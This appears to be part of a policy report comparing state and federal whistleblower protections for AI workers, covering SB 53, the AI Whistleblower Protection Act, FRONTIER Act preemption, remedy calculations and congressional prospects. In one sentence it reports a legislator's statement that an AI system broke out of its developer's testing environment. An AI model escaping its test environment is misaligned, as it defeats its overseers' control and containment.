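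The act could also make her warning more effective. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final order, with renewals. SB 53 already allows the attorney general to forward an employee's report to the federal government, so the evaluator's letter could reach an official with the power to act on it.

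The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give her a second claim, with two weak points. She would have to persuade a court that the Act's phrase "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" includes a state attorney general's office, and that she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. She could avoid the first problem by sending a copy of her letter to a member of Congress.

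Under the broad ban she would lose section 1107.1, and section 1102.5 would not help because she suspects no violation. She might sue for wrongful discharge under common law. In their letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the National Whistleblower Center and nine other organizations count 47 states that protect employees who report violations of state public policy. But courts look for that policy mainly in a state's laws, and the groups warn that preemption would leave workers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". That warning fits her position under the ban but is too pessimistic about the FRONTIER Act, which came seven months after the letter and would create federal duties whose violation workers could report.

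#### The infrastructure engineer

The engineer would gain the most certainty from the whistleblower bill. To win under section 1107.1 today, she would need a court to treat her as a covered employee, count a senator as "a federal authority", and accept that poor storage creates a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks she could be covered on a broad reading that includes anyone with some responsibility for information security.

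Section 1102.5 covers her whatever her duties, but only if she suspects a violation. She might have one to report, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, and to follow that framework. Even then, her letter to one senator may not be covered, because it may be neither a report to a government agency nor testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry.

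The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal framework, including cybersecurity for model weights, so after a year she could cite a federal violation. She would do better to write to the Commerce Department, because it is clearly a government agency.

The whistleblower bill would remove most of these difficulties. The engineer's report describes a lapse that "could potentially allow" theft of state-of-the-art technology, and the bill lists any member of Congress as a recipient. Under the broad ban alone, she would need to find a breach of some unrelated law.

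#### The contractor

California's two statutes cover only employees, so the contractor has no claim under either today, and the broad ban would take nothing from him there. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really an employee. In New York, section 740 covers contractors and would probably survive the ban because it is a general law.

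The federal bill covers independent contractors and reports to a supervisor, so it would protect a contractor who warned the developer's manager if the developer paid him directly. If a staffing agency paid him, that warning might not count as an internal report, although the same warning to a regulator would be protected.

#### The employee who speaks to a journalist

None of the four sets of laws lists journalists as recipients, so the marketing employee's position is the same under all of them. The content of her report is strong, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. She would have had a claim under section 1102.5 if she had sent the same documents to the attorney general.

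A worker who sent documents to both the attorney general and the press would be only partially protected. The company could say it dismissed her for the leak, and a court might accept this as a legitimate, independent reason even if her report to the attorney general had also contributed. Yet some important disclosures have come through the press. The whistleblower groups cite Meta's internal guidelines allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, which the public learned about from documents given to the media.

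### What a dismissed worker could recover

Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year, spent 18 months out of work, and then won. Her lost pay would be $600,000. The U.S. Senate bill would give her twice the back pay "otherwise owed", or $1.2 million before interest.

California law would normally give her less. An employer that violates section 1102.5 is liable for damages and a civil penalty, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth. FindLaw's text of the section caps the penalty at $10,000 per employee for each violation and awards it to the worker. CSU Dominguez Hills' notice to staff, *whistleblower protection act*, lists reinstatement and lost wages among the remedies and does not mention doubling the wages.

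| | California section 1102.5 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay, 18 months at $400,000 a year | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Additional amount from doubling | None | $600,000 |
| Civil penalty paid to the worker | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Total before interest and legal costs | Up to $610,000 | $1,200,000 |

The federal total is $590,000 higher. Both laws also let a successful worker recover attorney's fees. If she had found a job paying $300,000 a year after nine months, she would have earned $225,000 there, and her lost pay would fall to $375,000. She would then receive $750,000 under the federal bill or up to $385,000 in California.

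A California worker could recover more than these figures. Section 1102.5 allows damages for other losses, and a common-law suit for wrongful discharge can bring punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. A jury could therefore award more under state law than under the federal bill, but a worker can't count on it. If she sued under both, a court probably would not award her the same lost wages twice.

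The comparison is different for the other workers. The evaluator reported no violation, so she would have to rely on section 1107.1, which doesn't mention lost pay. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as applying the Labor Code's existing remedies and expects a worker who sues to be entitled to damages. If a court disagreed, the evaluator could still get an injunction and her legal fees, but might not recover lost pay. The contractor would recover nothing under California law. Federal law would entitle him to double back pay, but a court would have to decide how to apply "back pay" and reinstatement "with the same seniority status" to someone who was paid by contract.

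Equity could be worth more than all of these sums. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, which is more than the engineer's whole federal award.

California also gives workers procedural advantages that the federal bill lacks. A worker has one year to file a retaliation complaint with the state Labor Commissioner, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. The deadline at the federal Labor Department would probably be 90 days. Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation when punishment closely follows a report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. A worker who missed the federal deadline could still have a state claim, but only if federal law had not preempted it.

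### What the federal bill adds and what it lacks

The federal bill's largest gain is that it covers more people. It protects current and former employees and contractors whatever their duties, and it has no computing threshold. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and outsiders can't easily tell which companies have crossed its computing threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as having done so from public information. Others have probably crossed it since, but an employee of a smaller company would not need to know whether their employer had before relying on the federal bill.

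The federal bill also covers smaller harms than SB 53 does. The whistleblower groups' letter describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the letter, OpenAI's systems reportedly detected warning signs, but no employee would have had legal protection for reporting them outside the company. SB 53 would not have protected an employee who reported only the danger, because harm on that scale falls far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. The federal bill would protect an employee who reported a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety. The company might argue that a danger to individual users is not a danger to the public, but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

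The bill's omissions matter if state rules disappear. Its text confirms four of them.

- It names no state recipient. A state agency may fall within its general wording, as the evaluator would argue, but the only attorney general it mentions is evidently the federal one.
- It requires no internal reporting channel, anonymous or otherwise. The monthly updates and quarterly briefings that SB 53 requires have no federal counterpart.
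- It requires no notice of workers' rights. The Future of Privacy Forum identified the lack of a notice and an anonymous channel as the main ways in which the June draft's similar section falls short of the California and Illinois laws.
- It requires no official to publish figures on workers' reports. California's attorney general must produce such a report each year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual federal report from 2028, but only on critical safety incidents.

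The federal bill also does not protect a worker's relatives. An engineer might stay silent because her husband works for the same company, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that in the Bay Area both spouses often work in the AI industry. SB 53's protections do not cover relatives either, but section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member made a report protected by that section. Her husband would therefore have a state claim if she reported a suspected violation of the law, but not if she reported a danger that broke no law.

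### How the two federal bills would fit together

The whistleblower bill's protection for reports of federal violations would do little about catastrophic risk today, because few federal safety duties exist. The House text of the FRONTIER Act would create several, and a worker could report a suspected breach of any of them without proving that anyone was in danger.

| Duty under the FRONTIER Act | When it would begin | A report that the whistleblower bill would then protect |
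|---|---|---|
| Publish an accurate report on each new frontier model | On enactment | The company knowingly misstated a test result |
| Obey an emergency order | On enactment, if the Secretary issues one | Staff are still using a suspended model internally |
| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | When the federal channel opens, within 180 days | Managers concealed the theft of model weights |
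| Follow a published safety framework | After one year, for large developers | The company skipped a required test |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | After one year, for large developers | The company withheld records from the auditor |
| Give a licensed verifier access to records and staff | One year after a verifier with capacity gets a license, for very large developers | The company refused the verifier an interview |

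The framework duty would contribute the most to federal whistleblower protection. A large developer would have to "comply with" the framework it publishes, so its promises would become federal obligations. The whistleblower bill also covers violations of "rules and regulations", and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Each requirement it added would expand what workers could report, without a new act of Congress.

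Conversely, if the department raised the revenue and spending thresholds, companies that fell below them would have fewer federal duties, and their workers would have fewer violations to report. The categories for security lapses and unaddressed dangers would not change, because neither depends on a breach of law. The bill would therefore protect the engineer and the contractor even if Congress never created a safety duty. It would be weaker without meaningful AI laws, but the whistleblower groups overstate their case a little when they write that it "only fulfils its potential" alongside them.

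One of the new duties could also bring in criminal law, because a company or person that willfully violated an emergency order would commit a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The existing criminal ban on retaliating against people who report federal offenses to law enforcement would then protect an engineer who told the FBI that her company was secretly running a suspended model, even if the whistleblower bill never passed.

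The two bills leave a gap for workers who speak to private inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and verifiers access to a developer's personnel, but the whistleblower bill does not list private organizations as recipients of protected disclosures. An engineer fired for answering an auditor candidly might have no federal claim. Her claim would be stronger if the Commerce Department had ordered the assessment, since the whistleblower bill protects people who assist in a regulator's investigation. The inspectors' own staff would be better protected. A verifier's employee who told the department that her employer had concealed a finding would have a claim against the verifier, because the verifier pays her.

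### Drafting choices that would avoid a gap

#### Save state employee protections by name

Congress could add a savings clause to section 9 stating that the section does not preempt state laws or common-law claims that protect people from retaliation for reporting dangers or violations involving AI, or from contracts that forbid such reports. The clause should expressly refer to the preemption provision, because general wording about other remedies did not save Anna Botz's claim against her airline. A matching sentence in the whistleblower bill would prevent companies from arguing that Congress meant the new federal remedy to be exclusive.

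The Speak Out Act of 2022, which limits nondisclosure agreements in disputes over sexual harassment and assault, offers a model. It lets states enforce their own rules on such agreements if those rules are "at least as protective" of the right to speak freely, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. That test works for laws on a single point, but whistleblower statutes have several parts, so it would be safer to preserve state protections as a whole than to have judges decide which law is more protective.

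Saving section 1107.1 would not by itself preserve the safety duties whose violation employees may report. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* offers a possible solution for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow only the federal rule, but breaking that rule would also violate SB 53. Congress could expressly preserve this arrangement and invite states to extend it to safety frameworks. Companies would have one set of duties, and a breach would still violate state law, so covered employees could report it.

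#### Start preemption when the federal duties start

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no delayed start, but most of the federal duties do. If the Act became law on 1 March 2027, preemption would begin that day. The federal channel for incident reports might not open until 28 August 2027, and large developers would not need a federal framework until 1 March 2028. For the first six months, California might be unable to enforce its 15-day reporting rule while companies had no federal channel for reports.

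The simplest solution is to start preemption in each subject area when the federal duty in that area takes effect. A single effective date for the whole package would also work if Congress set it late enough for the Commerce Department to be ready. The ban on retaliation could start on enactment because companies don't need to prepare for it.

If Congress passed the two bills separately, it could provide that section 9 takes effect only after the AI Whistleblower Protection Act becomes law. It should also add a sentence preserving claims over earlier conduct. Section 9 forbids states to "enforce" certain laws, and without that sentence a company could argue that the ban ends a pending lawsuit over a dismissal from months earlier.

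#### Widen the list of recipients

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations. Giving them those powers would make little sense if employees were unsure whether they could safely write to those offices. Adding state attorneys general to the whistleblower bill's list would remove the main doubt about the evaluator's federal claim. Adding auditors and licensed verifiers would also protect staff who answer their questions.

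#### Carry over the notice and the anonymous channel

Congress could copy both requirements from SB 53 and apply the channel to large developers, as California does. Without an amendment, the Commerce Department might still be able to require a channel by regulation, because under the FRONTIER Act it must set minimum requirements for frameworks that address internal governance. That requirement would be less secure than one set by statute, since a later administration could remove it.

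Industry objects that paperwork requirements differ from state to state. Congress could address this by treating a company that uses the federal notice and reporting channel as complying with state notice and channel requirements, while leaving the states' bans on retaliation and their remedies in force.

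## The prospects of passing preemption and whistleblower protection together

Congress could adopt these drafting choices most easily by passing preemption and whistleblower protection in one statute. The June 2026 draft combined the two, but they have moved separately since July, and the leading whistleblower groups have refused to accept preemption in exchange for their bill.

### How the two came apart

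The June draft ran to 269 pages and covered research funding, cybersecurity, classroom curricula, teacher training and workforce programs as well as frontier AI safety. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan therefore divided it by subject, so that each committee would receive only the part under its jurisdiction.

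Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and named labor unions and consumer advocates among its opponents. They objected mainly to preemption, and the worker protection in section 113 did not win their support.

The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the act as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", reworked over seven weeks to narrow its preemption of state law. Section 113 was not one of those portions, since the Labor Department would enforce it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no employee protections.

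It is unclear where section 113 went when the draft was divided, because Saxena gives two accounts of the division and neither identifies a bill that contains the section. In one, eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. In the other, the eleven bills went to whichever committees had jurisdiction, and only those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it. If all eleven went to the Science Committee, section 113 is probably not in any of them, because that committee oversees research and technology, not retaliation complaints. If they went to several committees, an employment provision would normally have gone to the Education and Workforce Committee, and Saxena reports no action there.

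The sponsors may have seen no need for a new bill. Obernolte's H.R. 3460, from which he and Trahan copied most of section 113, was already pending in the House.

The split changed the bargain the sponsors were offering. Saxena reports that in June, Trahan's office said the draft would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Section 113 was the federal counterpart to the employee rules in two of those laws. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, dropped the federal right but also narrowed preemption to three subjects, none of which is employment. Workers in states without an AI whistleblower law would have gained a right under the June draft, so they lost more from the change than workers in California.

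Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors, came close to arguing for employee protection. In a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, she said that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under her bill, the public would still depend mostly on the company to report such incidents.

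### The whistleblower bill in the Senate

Three Republican senators (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz) introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Blackburn also wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, one of the broader preemption proposals, so at least one senator supports both preemption and whistleblower protection.

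The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on his own bill. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, asking him to support it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they included whistleblower groups such as the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, the AI safety group Encode AI, the National Consumers League and the National Employment Law Project. The groups argued that insiders' disclosures about Silicon Valley had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

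A year after the letter, the bill's latest action was still its referral to the committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker.

#### The attempt at unanimous consent

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not name an objector or give a reason. The objection may never have been public, because party leaders usually ask every Senate office about such a request in advance, and a senator who objects then can stop it without speaking on the floor.

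A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so a failed request is very weak evidence of how many senators oppose a bill. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring advanced AI models to have a "kill switch". Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription software (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

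Paul's complaint about breadth could also apply to Grassley's bill, which would cover a hospital or a bank that broke federal law while using AI. The complaint would be weaker in that case, because the bill does not require anyone to change a product. This does not mean that Paul was the senator who stopped Grassley.

Wide support has not been enough to pass other bills either. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the energy costs of data centers. Its sponsor first tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. When Republicans then forced a vote, the bill got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Democrats called it toothless because companies could ignore it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Senators were about to leave Washington to campaign,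 and neither party wanted to give the other a success.

AI bills were also competing with each other for attention. Hawley, one of Grassley's cosponsors, was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a different AI bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election.

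### Who would accept a trade

A package could pass if supporters of either preemption or whistleblower protection accepted the other in return. Most of those involved have stated a position on preemption, but far fewer have said anything about employees.

#### The sponsors

Obernolte supports both measures. Legal 500 quotes him as saying that people who identify threats must be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation". He also presented the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "clear rules of the road". In July, Trahan also spoke of "a single, clear national standard".

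They have since diverged on preemption. Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would switch to floor preemption and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Staff who work on such systems would be well placed to notice violations, which strengthens the case for adding an employee section to the same bill.

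#### The White House

The administration wants preemption, and its February 2026 letter against Utah's HB 286 shows that it will oppose a state AI bill even when a Republican wrote it. The letter rejected the whole bill, so it reveals little about the White House's view of a ban on retaliation. President Trump has also resisted calls for more federal oversight, which put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

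The president might object less to whistleblower protection than to new safety duties, since it gives no regulator power over a model. But the bill would expose companies to jury trials and double back pay, which he could see as inconsistent with the "minimally burdensome" standard he asks for.

#### Industry groups

Trade groups argue for preemption mainly on the basis of cost. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

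Even if the estimate were right, it would give industry little reason to fight over whistleblower rules. The savings come from businesses adopting AI sooner, and a ban on punishing safety engineers at a few developers would hardly affect the pace of adoption. Matt Schruers, the association's head, said at the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". The association asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, the law containing the state's new employee rules, but the objection Broadband Breakfast quotes was about a fragmented regulatory environment.

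A single federal whistleblower right would burden industry less than audits or incident reports, and Broadband Breakfast lists it among the concessions industry might make in exchange for preemption. Employers' lawyers may still resist the danger standard, as the Fisher Phillips warning about "subjective concerns" shows.

#### The AI laboratories

The laboratories have been far more willing to discuss transparency than employee rights. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told the conference covered by Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. He did not include whistleblower protection among them. No AI developer is among the 22 groups that wrote to Cassidy or the six organizations that the Office of Sen. Coons (2025) listed as endorsing the bill.

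A developer whose policy already lets staff report to Congress, as OpenAI's does, could support the bill with little change to that policy. But the bill would make the promise enforceable in court, which may explain the companies' caution.

Some of their employees have been more outspoken. Staff at leading AI companies endorsed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence. They included an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who said he was not speaking for his employer. Giving an opinion about policy is much less risky than telling a regulator what happened inside the company.

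#### Whistleblower groups, unions and the states

Whistleblower groups want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act without preemption. The National Whistleblower Center endorsed the bill and later led the letter against preemption, and Transparency International U.S. rejected accepting preemption in exchange for whistleblower protection. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also welcomed the bill in a release from the Office of Sen. Grassley, then criticized the June draft for its preemption clause, even though section 113 of the draft gave workers largely the same right as the bill. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them, but the expansion could lose some Republican votes.

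Their practical objection is that preemption would leave workers with fewer violations to report. That objection would be weaker if the FRONTIER Act replaced most of the state duties with federal ones.

The unions have explained their position in less detail publicly. Tech Times counts them among the opponents of the June draft. Two organizations that work on employment issues, the National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA, signed the 2025 letter supporting Grassley's bill. Opposing the draft and supporting the bill are consistent if the unions object to preemption and not to section 113.

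The 203 state lawmakers who signed the June letter were equally unwilling to accept the package. One of them, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, which will strengthen his position when he reintroduces his Utah bill.

According to Keith, Fiefia told the December panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Catastrophic risk is the subject of SB 53, so his position leaves room for a deal on frontier AI that includes strong federal whistleblower protection. It would not satisfy the California and New York lawmakers who have already legislated on catastrophic risk.

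### The calendar

In mid-September Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing when the House returned in November. He thought its sponsors could then combine the pieces of the package into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. At the time, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. But the election changed the sponsors' incentives, because Democrats who expect a majority in January have little reason to accept in December a compromise from July. Trahan has published only an outline of her new version.

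The annual defense bill is the most plausible vehicle left this year, because Congress nearly always passes one. Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to it in 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the push this year is to add limits on chip exports, after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have supported adding them. Adding AI preemption would start a separate fight over a bill that both leaders want to finish.

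The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. The bills that cleared the Science Committee in July would need committee approval again, while the whistleblower bill would lose little because no committee has acted on it.

The Illinois act and New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins. Preemption would then displace duties that companies have begun to follow in three large states, and more states may soon join them. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30.

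#### The new majorities

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Democrats could pass a bill through the House without Republican help, but they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 Republican representatives.

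The whistleblower bill would have 59 votes, one short of the Senate threshold, if all 56 Democrats backed it and its three Republican sponsors were still in the Senate and supported it again. A Democrat will also take over the labor committee, which has held the bill since 2025. But Grassley will be in the minority, so the bill will need a Democrat to press for it. Some Republicans who tolerated a colleague's bill may be less comfortable with a Democratic one.

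Committee jurisdiction could keep the two measures apart in the new Congress as well. Energy and Commerce handles the FRONTIER Act, and the labor committees handle retaliation. A select panel on AI could in principle draft a joint package. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out such a panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not stated his view.

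The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House could also help the whistleblower bill pass, though less. It has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to draw on their contacts in industry and government when responding to AI incidents. Employees who speak to those members would be safer under the bill, which protects reports to any member of Congress, so the caucus has a direct interest in passing it.

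### Four possible outcomes

*Neither bill passes.* This is by far the most likely result before 3 January. The FRONTIER Act's new text is unpublished, the whistleblower bill has already failed to get unanimous consent, and about a month remains. It may also be the result through 2027. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the July text the best AI safety bill ever introduced, thought that passing such legislation still looked like "a pretty heavy lift". If neither bill passes, state protections would stay in force, and workers in other states would have to wait for protection.

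*Preemption passes alone.* Whistleblower groups fear this outcome most, but the election has made it less likely. A Democratic House is unlikely to pass a broad ban on state laws, and the Senate rejected one almost unanimously in 2025. Congress is more likely to enact Trahan's floor version than a broad ban, and to do so without an employee section because labor provisions belong to another committee. That version would displace far less state law, and state rules against retaliation would probably survive it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, supports the FRONTIER Act but asked its sponsors to ensure that no state law is displaced before its federal replacement is ready. The same condition would help workers if Congress applied it to employee rules.

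In the next Congress, the whistleblower bill looks more likely to pass alone than preemption does. The bill is short, has sponsors from both parties and imposes no duties on a company that does not retaliate. But it has gone more than 18 months without a committee vote, so broad approval has not given anyone a strong reason to act on it. A public case of a company retaliating against a worker who reported a real danger could provide that reason. The greatest uncertainty is whether the president would sign the bill, since Democrats could not override a veto without many Republican votes.

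A package combining preemption and whistleblower protection would suit a president who wants a national standard and might accept employee protection as part of it. But Trahan's version, which sets a floor, gives industry and the White House much less than they asked for. Companies would still face stricter rules in California, so supporters of preemption would gain less and concede less in return. A ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, would give them more but would probably lose the support of most Democrats and the whistleblower groups.

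A deal would therefore have to treat the subjects differently. Congress could set one national rule for audits and incident reports, where industry's complaint about duplicate paperwork is strongest, and leave state retaliation laws alone while adding a federal right. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption already does part of this, and adding the employee section from the June draft would do the rest. Obernolte has sponsored both parts, so his decision on Trahan's revision may be the best early sign of whether such a package could pass.
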